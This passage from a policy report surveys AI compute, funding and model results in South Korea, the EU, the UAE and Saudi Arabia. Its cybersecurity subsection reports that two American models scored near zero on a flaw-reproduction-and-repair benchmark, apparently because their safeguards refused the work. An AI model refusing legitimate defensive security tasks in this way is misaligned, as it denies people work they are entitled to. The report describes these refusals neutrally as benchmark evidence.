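The budget overlaps too. Kim Sun-min, an opposition member of the National Assembly, complained that the government described two separate programmes but submitted a combined plan. The ministry said it had no separate GPU budget for the competition. It has still promised 1,000 GPUs to each of the two finalists for 2027, and in October it had no specific plan for distributing the new chips.

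The competition spread chips over several teams, whereas the frontier programme will concentrate them on one project, which the competing companies told the ministry was necessary. A drawback that critics mention less often is that concentration can exclude the strongest team. Motif, which built the best model, was not among the five teams chosen in 2025 and entered only because Naver's disqualification left a vacancy. If the ministry had picked a single team at the start, it would almost certainly have missed Motif.

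The timetable makes the choice harder, because the ministry planned to invite applications for the frontier programme in December, but the competition will not choose its two finalists until February. One of the competition's expert judges told Lee Na-yeon that companies were bound to find this confusing. The finalists will not automatically join the frontier programme, though the ministry is considering giving them some priority.

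#### The budget vote

The National Assembly passed the 825 trillion won budget for 2027 on 2 December 2026. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the two main parties agreed to create the Future Fund, which will invest the extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. The opposition People Power Party had wanted to use the revenue to pay down government debt. The ministry intends to draw its equity in the frontier programme from this fund, so Korea's chip makers are indirectly paying for much of the attempt.

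The science ministry's share of the budget is 29.7 trillion won, including 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The three items in the September proposal add up to 4.675 trillion, so the final budget seems to keep roughly all of the frontier money. The exact amount is still uncertain because the ministry published only about two pages on its final budget, as SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조* notes, and the released figures do not list the frontier programme separately.

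### Data centres, and who will use them

Korea's plans for data centres are far larger than either programme. According to Kan and colleagues, the country announced a $919 billion investment in July 2026 to build 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. SK Group is to build 5 gigawatts of the first phase, GS Group 2.4 and Naver 1. ABC Color's *Seúl destinará al menos 7.540 millones de dólares a la IA* (2026) gives a similar total, at least $947 billion, for "megaprojects" that also include semiconductors and physical AI (AI for robots and other machines). Data centres may therefore receive less than the full $919 billion.

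Construction has started. By September, SemiAnalysis had identified three active sites with a planned total of 4.4 gigawatts. It considers the 2029 date aggressive but achievable. On 28 November, GS broke ground on a complex in Gangwon province that could cost up to $90 billion. If Korea finishes the first phase on time, it will have added data-centre capacity equal to about a third of what China has today.

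Very little of this capacity is for Korean models. Motif's 768 chips draw less than 2 megawatts. Even if each Vera Rubin GPU needs twice as much power as one of Motif's chips, the 10,000 in the frontier programme would take about 50 megawatts, less than 1% of the first phase. Kan and colleagues expect Anthropic or OpenAI to buy much of the capacity, though they give no percentage. They argue that Korea could still expand its own efforts dramatically if it had to, but that depends on the contracts. If American companies have leased the chips for years ahead, the government can use them for a national model only by waiting or by breaking the leases. Breaking them would be a drastic step against companies from the country that supplies the chips.

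Korea can pay for land, power and buildings, but it cannot make a competitive AI accelerator in large numbers. The Korean startups Rebellions and FuriosaAI design accelerators, and Upstage won praise in the competition for using FuriosaAI's. But both chip designers are well behind Nvidia and AMD in software, availability and the number of chips in use, so the large Korean projects run on Nvidia hardware. SK Group has committed to 2 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems and Naver to another 200 megawatts, while Samsung reportedly plans a cluster of more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs.

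Samsung and SK Hynix do not remove this dependence, because they mainly supply Nvidia with memory. Nvidia needs that memory, which gives Korea some bargaining power, but the announcement of SK's 2-gigawatt project disclosed neither guaranteed volumes nor preferential access to GPUs. The bargaining may even have favoured Nvidia. Kan and colleagues believe that Nvidia has used Korea's data-centre plans to deepen its relationship with SK Hynix, and has probably secured favourable prices and large volumes of memory for 2027.

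## France and the European Union

Europe's strongest developer, Mistral AI in Paris, is a private company funded by investors, whereas South Korea's attempt at a frontier model depends on the state. Most of the funding in the European Union's own frontier AI programmes is for data centres that nobody has started building, and the one large model the EU has commissioned will come from a company other than Mistral. Mistral is therefore the main test of whether Europe could become a third centre.

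### Mistral's money and owners

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, the largest equity round ever by a European technology company, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity as co-leads. Other investors include the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which led the previous round. American investors include Nvidia, BlackRock and the venture capital firm a16z.

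The €3 billion is enormous for a European startup but small for a frontier developer. It equals less than two weeks of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at their August rate, and is about what the South Korean government plans to put into its frontier programme. *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in February against 13,800 Nvidia chips in a new data centre near Paris, or about $60,000 per chip. At that price, the whole €3 billion would buy about 57,000 more, though Mistral also has to pay its staff. Even if each of those chips does the work of two or three H100s, together they would have only about an eighth of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

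Mistral has foreign shareholders but still decides in Paris what to train and release. As a private company, however, it could be sold. Canada's Cohere bought Germany's best-known AI company, Aleph Alpha, in April 2026. Aicentral argues that investors expect to cash out eventually and that governments can't stop them just by wanting sovereignty. European governments can review foreign takeovers, so this is too strong as a general rule, but it is a fair warning about relying on one company. Mistral also depends on Nvidia for its chips. Europe's main counterweight is the chip-equipment monopoly of ASML, a separate company based in the Netherlands.

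### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of its new flagship model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October. Like Motif 3, it is a mixture-of-experts model. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, and it can process images as well as text. The Romanian site StartupCafe reports that Mistral trained it for two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the number of chips as 3,800. With either number, the training run was probably below SB 53's threshold.

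At the launch, Mistral said that the model significantly outperformed every open-weight model from the United States or Europe and was the best open model for cybersecurity, finance and law, Tech.eu reported. In the company's own results, it beat the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a benchmark of legal work and scored three times as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mistral acknowledged that the model was worse at programming than GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

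The independent results are less flattering. Artificial Analysis gave the preview 38 on the version of its Intelligence Index in use in October, the highest score for any model from outside the United States and China. (Motif 3's 47 in August came from a different version, so the two numbers are not comparable.) At least five Chinese open models scored higher, as Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* shows:

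| Model | Developer | Index score | Active parameters | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46 | 42 billion | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 45 | 40 billion | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 44 | 104 billion | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 42 | 18 billion | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39 | 16 billion | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | Mistral | 38 | 49–52 billion | $1.13 |

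Two of the Chinese models that beat Mistral's Large 4 use less than half as many active parameters and cost about a quarter as much per task, so a customer who only wants a model to download, and does not care where it comes from, has little reason to choose Mistral's. The best Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones, which puts Large 4 more than half a year behind the frontier.

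Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October. It was still training the model when the preview came out, so it expected the final version to do better. In late November Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* listed the finished model as open, with a score of 26 on a newer and evidently harder version of the index. The preview scores 25 on that version, so the extra training added only one point, but the finished model completed each task in about half the time and at half the cost.

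The same page gives some reason for optimism. Mistral Medium 3.5, which the company was offering in May, scores just 5. It is a smaller model, so the comparison exaggerates Mistral's progress, but a jump from 5 to 26 in a little over five months suggests that the company's researchers can make good use of more chips when they get them.

#### The cybersecurity result

Mistral's best independent result is in cybersecurity. On a test in which models reproduce and repair software flaws, Large 4 solved 82% of the tasks, more than any of the other models that Tom's Hardware lists. Mistral also says that the model ranks among the top five in the world on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, which averages this test with two others. The index does put it there, but largely because American models refused to do some of the work:

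| Model | Cyber Index | Reproducing and repairing flaws | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 50 | 82% | 51% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 | 1% | 58% | 27% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both did better than Large 4 on the other two tests. Their near-zero scores on the first test probably reflect their safeguards much more than their ability, so the ranking is poor evidence that Mistral has caught up.

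Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Journal du Net that some customers cannot use closed models to defend themselves because their access is limited or missing. His colleague Pierre Stock added that nobody can cut off a model once copies of its weights are all over the internet. The suspension of Fable 5 in June gives European banks and ministries good reason to take this sales argument seriously. The French armed forces signed an agreement with Mistral in January. Attackers can also download the weights, however. Mistral blocks malicious requests on its own servers, but cannot block them when the model runs elsewhere.

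#### Renting out chips and hosting Chinese models

Mistral also sells computing capacity and runs other developers' models for its customers. Artificial Analysis lists GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, among them. Mistral describes its models, data centres and products as a single "sovereign" package, in which customers keep control of their data, the model, the hardware and the finished system.

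A Chinese model partly fits that description. When Mistral runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines, Z.ai cannot switch it off and does not need to see the customer's data. But the customer does not control how Z.ai trained the model or whether there will be another one. Mistral's hosting of GLM-5.2 also suggests that some customers wanted something Mistral's own models did not provide. In August, two months before Large 4 came out, Mistral announced its plans to host open models in Europe, so this may have been a stopgap.

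The business helps Mistral pay for its chips, which would otherwise earn nothing between training runs. But the chips can't train the next model while they are serving customers. More importantly, a company that can support itself by running other developers' models doesn't need a frontier model of its own. Europe might then have a reliable AI supplier whose best models come from Hangzhou or Beijing. That would give European governments much of the protection they wanted after June, but it would not make Europe a third centre, because a third centre has to decide for itself what its models learn.

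Mistral plans to have one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, according to IO+. SK Group alone is supposed to build five gigawatts in South Korea by 2029. Europe would therefore need to find most of the additional computing power elsewhere, most obviously in the EU's own programmes.

### The EU's programmes

#### A model in 24 languages

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is the EU's most direct attempt to produce a frontier model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) set out its terms in February. A single winner would train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters, meant to outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks. The prize was up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of the EU's public supercomputers for one year. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and European governments, manages these supercomputers.

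On 19 June the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium's model will cover all 24 official EU languages. Domyn has already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a German blog post, which also notes that the announcement gave no release date or licence.

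The prize of 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity probably amounts to one or two thousand chips. Aicentral describes it as more than any private European company has assembled, but its own figures contradict this. Mistral financed 13,800 chips in February, and EuroHPC would need over 550,000 for 2.5% of them to match that. Europe's most powerful AI supercomputer has about 25,000. A year's use of one or two thousand chips is enough to train a respectable model, perhaps on the scale of Large 4, but is very unlikely to produce one that beats the state of the art. The project makes more sense as a way of getting good open models in Maltese and Estonian, which commercial developers have little incentive to provide.

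#### The gigafactories

The EU plans to spend far more on "AI gigafactories", large data centres that companies will build and run with public support. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the plan in February 2025. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission expected four or five proposals and received 77, covering 60 sites. The Commission opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. The EU and eighteen member states will buy computing time in advance, so that private investors have a guaranteed customer, but they will not own the sites.

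The tender has two lots. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists the sums and the required capacity relative to Europe's best existing AI factory. According to the news agency Agence Europe, that factory has a capacity of 25,000 advanced processors.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
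| EU money per project, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |
| Processors, first phase | at least 25,000 | up to 50,000 |
| Processors, second phase | at least 75,000 | at least 100,000 |

If all seven sites reached the second phase, Europe would gain at least 600,000 advanced AI processors, more than forty times the number Mistral financed in February. The EU would pay up to €5 billion, member states would match it, and the Commission hopes private investors will add €20 billion.

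The programme has made little progress so far, and its deadlines have been postponed repeatedly. In October the Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December because nobody had submitted one, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then extended the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their national budgets and commit their share. At the end of November the Lot 2 deadline moved again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

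Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the November delay very regrettable but said member states had asked for it. She hopes projects can start within a year. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, which looks tight because Lot 1 is open until February. The sites must start operating within 18 months of signing, so the first phase would probably open in the second half of 2028.

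Serious bidders include a consortium of Spain's government, Catalonia, Banco Santander, Telefónica and others. In November, Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three partners announced a joint bid for linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Nokia, *European technology leaders form AI Gigafactory Northern consortium*, 2026). But some companies are losing interest. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet's interviews, reports that very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Participants also objected to having to split each site's capacity equally between training and running models, because they estimate demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running.

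#### Bets on a different kind of AI

Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, doubts that Europe should join the current race. Its *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) announced a €125 million competition for laboratories working on new kinds of models and cheaper ways of training them. SPRIND planned to fund ten teams for two years from July 2026. Up to three would go forward in autumn 2028, each in a position to raise €1 billion.

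The budget is at most €12.5 million per team, slightly less than the estimated compute bill for Motif 3. That is sensible for testing unusual ideas, and nobody has shown that the current way of building models is the only one that works. The plan is weaker if a team succeeds, because American and Chinese laboratories could adopt a better method as soon as they learned of it and apply it with far more chips. A European laboratory would therefore have to keep its discovery secret or very quickly raise much more than €1 billion.

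There is also a proposal for a non-profit European frontier laboratory. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that lists the laboratory's early priorities as agents, reinforcement learning, AI for physical machines and "world models" (models that predict how an environment will change). The laboratory would do research too far from the market for companies and let its staff start new companies. In February, its backers had not settled its funding, location or leadership.

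### Why Europe's wealth has not become comparable spending

The EU has the largest economy of any candidate, several times the size of South Korea's. But its institutions have so far committed only about €1 billion to the AI gigafactories, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), published when the tender opened.

The budget rules explain most of the difference between €1 billion and the advertised €5 billion. The EU sets its spending in seven-year plans, and the current one ends in 2027. The first phase of all seven gigafactories would cost the EU exactly €1 billion, which it has. The remaining €4 billion is for the second phase and depends on the 2028–34 budget, which member states are still negotiating. A company that bids now must plan for a site that will later double or triple in size, without knowing whether its main public customer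 will have any money. The public share may also be less than the stated 34% of the cost, because Fakti.bg reports that this figure applies only to the chips, not to buildings, networks, staff or electricity.

The EU budget is only about 1% of the members' combined national income, so large projects also need money from national governments, which expect something in return. EuroHPC JU requires every site to have a commitment from the host country's government. The seven gigafactories must be spread over at least seven member states, according to *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) from the German business site Mittelstand Cafe, and the German government wants at least one in Germany. This rule brings in more governments but rules out putting all the chips in one place. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion but got €10 billion from EU and national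 budgets combined.

Little of the money in the EU's headline AI figures is firm. Von der Leyen's €200 billion target for AI investment consists of €150 billion pledged by companies and investors and another €50 billion that the EU wants to mobilise. Warso and Keseru (2026), in *From Frameworks to Factories*, tried to trace such sums and found them scattered over several budget lines, the European Investment Bank and mixed public-private funds. The EU has no consistent way of marking which spending is for AI. Announcements often mix money spent with money promised, and the private initiative behind most of the €200 billion gives few details about how it will allocate the funds. The target is therefore almost useless for comparing Europe with the American companies, whose spending is visible in chips and buildings.

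Private capital has not filled the gap. Mistral's €3 billion round was a record for the European technology sector, and Mistral needed a Korean company to lead it. SPRIND's plan faces a similar difficulty because its three winners would have to raise another €3 billion between them. Investors did back Mistral once it had large customers such as Airbus and HSBC, so having too few companies worth financing may be as much to blame as scarce capital.

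Electricity is currently a less pressing constraint than money, because the gigafactories are already late and nobody has yet tried to connect one to the grid. Still, new data centres in Europe's established hubs can wait years for a connection. A gigafactory with 100,000 processors would need roughly 250 megawatts if its chips drew as much power as Motif's, more than Huawei's site at Horinger. The Nokia consortium plans to spread its chips over four countries, partly so that it can build where grid capacity is available. This gets chips running sooner, but training a single model across distant sites is harder than training it in one building.

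### The case for concentrating the money

Those who think Europe could still succeed usually argue that it has enough money but divides it among too many recipients. The Grand Challenge reflects this view by giving the whole prize to one consortium. Lample makes the same argument for Mistral when he says that the model will keep improving as the company expands its training capacity. Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) goes further, complaining that people who describe Europe as merely catching up overlook how much is already under way, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so and has yet to release the model.

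Large 4 gives this argument some support. It came from a company with 4,000 chips, and in the October tests it scored within one point of a DeepSeek model and within eight of the best Chinese open model. One Lot 2 gigafactory would have 25 times as many chips. If the EU and its members gave a whole site to one developer, they would also solve the problem of weak demand, because that developer would use every chip for training when nobody else wanted to rent them.

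A site is unlikely to reach 100,000 processors, the second phase, before 2029. If the compute used to train leading models keeps growing fourfold a year, as it has since 2010, it will be about 32 times today's level by the spring of 2029. Newer chips might be three times as fast as those that trained Large 4, which would give the site about 75 times the computing power of Mistral's October cluster. On these assumptions, a developer using the whole site would roughly halve its disadvantage in compute. If it could use only the half that the tender reserves for training, its disadvantage would be about the same as today.

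One gigafactory devoted to a single developer could keep Europe about as far behind the leaders as it is now, but catching up would take several, available sooner. The full €30 billion might pay for that if one developer could use all seven sites, but most of the governments contributing would have to accept that they were funding a laboratory in another country. They would also have to choose the developer early, and South Korea would have missed its best team by doing that. The EU has already given its only large prize of computing time to a consortium that Mistral does not lead. Aicentral adds that backing a single developer leaves no fallback if it fails.

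A less drastic option would be to let several developers compete for small amounts of computing time, then give the best one most of a gigafactory's capacity for its next model. The EU could do this with the computing time it will buy anyway. It would still have to persuade the seven or more host countries to give up their share, and it has until about 2028 to do so.

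## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have few of the problems delaying Europe's AI gigafactories. Each has plenty of energy, can spend state money without other governments' agreement, and can order a data centre and its power station at the same time. But neither has many AI researchers of its own. The Emirates has recruited abroad and now has an open-weight model about as good as South Korea's best. Most of the new computing capacity in both countries, however, is for paying customers, many of them American.

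### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE-US AI Campus is a planned group of data centres near Abu Dhabi with a capacity of up to five gigawatts. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Everything after that phase is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cost of the first phase at $30 billion and reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

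The first 200 megawatts of the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi are due by the end of 2026. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) says 500, but most other accounts say 200. Khazna, the company building the site, said in August that it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and was on schedule, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National still listed the 200 megawatts as expected and said it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

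The partners mostly talk about using the campus to run finished models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the gigawatt of capacity, once completed, could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said the campus could serve about half the world's population, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The state oil company, ADNOC, is a large local customer already buying American models. On 2 November it agreed to use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate production and sales, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

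Even the first 200 megawatts could train a very large model. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, runs about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on slightly more power. If each chip does the work of two or three H100s, a similar cluster in Abu Dhabi would reach SB 53's threshold in about two weeks. The UAE may therefore have enough chips on its soil for a frontier training run well before South Korea or the EU does. Whether an Emirati developer could use them depends on G42's contracts and the US government.

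### Why companies want to build there

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a Carnegie Endowment investment model to estimate what the same 100-megawatt AI data centre would be worth over twelve years in each of ten countries. The Emirates came first and the United States second, which helps explain the Emirates' appeal to data-centre investors.

Their main finding is that the time needed to get a site running matters more than the price of electricity. A full 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, so every month of delay is expensive. Chips make up most of the cost and are priced much the same everywhere, which leaves little room for cheap land or labour to make a difference. For an American site worth about $10 billion over its life, the model gives these losses:

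| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A typical large project in the Emirates takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians, and the best American projects are much faster. OpenAI switched on the first part of the Abilene site in 13 months.

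Speed explains the Emirates' lead over Germany and South Korea better than their lead over the United States. In the model, a two-month speedup is worth a little over $100 million, or about 1% of the site's value. Yet American projects would have to speed up by nine months to overtake Emirati ones, so much of the difference must come from something else, perhaps taxes, which the model also includes.

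One reason the Emirates builds quickly is that state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. An American developer may wait years for a grid connection, behind about 2,300 gigawatts of other projects. But the Emirates doesn't have the five gigawatts to spare that the full campus would need. The National calculates that the campus would raise national electricity consumption by about a quarter. A solar and battery project due in 2027 will supply one gigawatt round the clock, and a new gas plant for data centres will supply another. Even if the campus got all the power from both, it would need three more gigawatts.

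Carnegie's model measures investors' return on a data centre, and its hypothetical site is too small for frontier training. A high ranking means that a country can attract tenants, but it is very little evidence of whether anyone there can build a frontier model. Saudi Arabia is not among the ten countries, though it also offers cheap power and land.

### The Iran war

The rankings also leave out the war that began in February 2026, when American and Israeli air strikes on Iran led it to attack Gulf states that host American forces. In March Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. An Iranian military video in April named Stargate UAE as a target and mapped its location, near an air base that hosts American troops. The two sides reached a deal in June, but hostilities later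 escalated again, and in October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities could be targets if the conflict resumed.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two war scenarios for the Emirates. In the first, a short war delays projects by six months, raises building costs by 10% and adds an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital cost, which puts Emirati returns 1.7% below American ones. In the second, a longer war delays projects by a year and brings cost increases twice as large. Emirati returns then fall 7.8% below American ones, and the country drops to sixth place.

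The insurance assumption may be too low. One estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the price of war cover in the Gulf at 5% of the insured value. Owners might insure only part of a site, and some measures of risk have since stabilised, but a premium near that level would make the Emirates much less attractive than even the longer scenario suggests.

Construction has held up surprisingly well. Khazna says the war caused no delivery delays because the company had already bought the equipment and moved it to the site. But Khazna has a reason to reassure its customers, and stockpiled equipment cannot protect later phases for which nobody has ordered equipment. The war disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, and much of the building material would have to come through them.

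The later phases may look very different. Six people told Reuters that the Emirates was revising the plan, and four of them said it would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for military data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Spreading data centres across several sites makes sense for a business that answers users' requests, because a strike on one site leaves the others running, but it makes training harder. If the Emirates spreads out the remaining four gigawatts, its infrastructure will be better suited to hosting finished models than to training new ones.

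On 10 October a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia then postponed its main investment conference until next year.

### Humain

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, started in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51%, and the oil company Saudi Aramco has held the other 49% since 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

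Part of its infrastructure is already running. By early September Humain had launched a cloud service on Nvidia chips and was also serving customers on AMD's, as TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports. The same article mentions an agreement to develop sovereign AI with France's Mistral. Humain announced several larger projects in October:

| Project | Capacity | Planned start | Users |
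|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell systems | 14 MW, about 6,000 GPUs | late 2026 | Humain's cloud customers |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | 50 MW | June 2027 | an unnamed American client |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | 20 MW | July or August 2027 | Humain's cloud customers |
| First part of a campus at Neom | 100 MW | late 2027 | Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, for up to half |

The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the two Vera Rubin projects, which together cover about 21,000 GPUs, still need final agreements. Nebius has signed only a preliminary agreement for the Neom site, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*.

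The American client's share of the Vera Rubin order is about 15,000 GPUs, 50% more than South Korea plans to buy for its whole frontier programme. Humain would keep about 6,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, plus the 6,000 Blackwell chips, for its own cloud. Those are enough for a respectable training run, but Humain needs the income from renting them out. According to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), it wants to rely less on its shareholders, and plans to sign up customers before it builds and then borrow against their contracts. That plan makes it hard to set aside a large cluster for months to train a model that might earn nothing.

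Humain is aiming for 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. The projects in the table add up to less than 200 megawatts, so the 2027 target looks very ambitious even if Humain has others under way. If each chip used as much power as those in its Nvidia orders, 1.7 gigawatts would power at least half a million GPUs.

### What Washington asks in return

Neither country can buy these GPUs without American approval. In exchange for Nvidia chips and other technology, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The Emirati ambassador said in May that the first advanced chips for the Emirates had arrived. He also said his country was "not hedging" on American technology and had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over the next decade.

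The US government approved Humain's purchase of 35,000 Blackwell chips during a visit by the Saudi crown prince, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. Humain expected to need 400,000 over four years. Amit Jain, the head of Luma AI, a Californian company that was about to move work to Saudi Arabia, said the approval had removed the biggest uncertainty. The first chips did arrive, as Jain expected, but the approval covered less than a tenth of what Humain said it needed. While the rest depends on later decisions, an American administration can slow either country's expansion by not signing the next licence.

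Both countries have more bargaining power than most chip importers. OpenAI and Oracle would lose a large site if Washington stopped the chip exports, and Emirati money helps to pay for data centres in the United States. But this leverage mainly helps the two countries host more computing for American companies, because those companies have little reason to lobby for chips that would go to an Emirati competitor.

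The promise about China also limits the alternatives. An Emirati developer that lost access to Nvidia's chips could in principle turn to Huawei, but only by breaking the agreement that the campus depends on. Renting capacity to Chinese companies is difficult too, because the November rule on overseas data centres requires a licence for all but small amounts.

### The Emirati models

The strongest evidence that money can make up for a small research base comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 it set up the Institute of Foundation Models, which works from Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, on 3 September 2026, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with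 training data, code* reports that the institute published the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the weights, so that others can retrace how it built the models. Chinese developers usually reveal much less.

The largest model, K2 Horizon 375B, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at launch, 30 points more than the institute's previous model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). South Korea's Motif 3 had also scored 47 in August.

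The comparison with Mistral is less certain. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* lists K2 Horizon at 31, evidently on a later version of the index. That score is seven points behind the preview of Mistral Large 4 if it comes from the October version, but five points ahead of the finished Mistral model if it comes from the harder version in use by late November. The October version seems more likely, because Mistral's preview was then the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China.

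#### How the institute trained K2 Horizon

The institute trained the largest model from scratch on Nvidia H200 chips. The K2 Team's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives 23.6 billion active parameters, 15.1 trillion tokens of initial training and about 1.9 trillion more in a second stage. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (23.6 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is more than twice the estimate for Motif 3 but only about a fortieth of SB 53's threshold. The Abilene-sized cluster described above could do it in less than half a day.

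K2 Horizon would have satisfied South Korea's rule that teams start from untrained weights, but it was trained on a great deal of text generated by other developers' models. The institute generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text to use in the family's initial training. More than a trillion of these are worked solutions to mathematical problems, generated by Alibaba's Qwen3 and an open-weight model from OpenAI. Later, the team took most of its fine-tuning examples from two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3.

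This is awkward for a country that has promised to cut its AI ties with China. Downloading a public model is not a partnership, and nobody can take back the copies the institute already has. But its next model would be harder to build if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights or Washington decided that the promise covers those weights.

The team's own tests give a rough comparison between K2 Horizon and other models. On a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, K2 Horizon completed 70% of tasks in an average of 25 turns, while Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 80% in fewer than half as many. K2 Horizon did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of using software tools, but fell far behind the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on very difficult scientific questions.

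#### Jais and Falcon

G42's best-known models belong to the Jais family, which specialises in Arabic. G42's AI company, Inception, developed *Jais 2* (2026) with MBZUAI and the American chip maker Cerebras. *Jais 3* (2026), from November, trains the finished K2 Horizon models further, raising their average score on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points. K2 Horizon's open weights are also Emirati, which suggests that the country can get several products out of one expensive training run.

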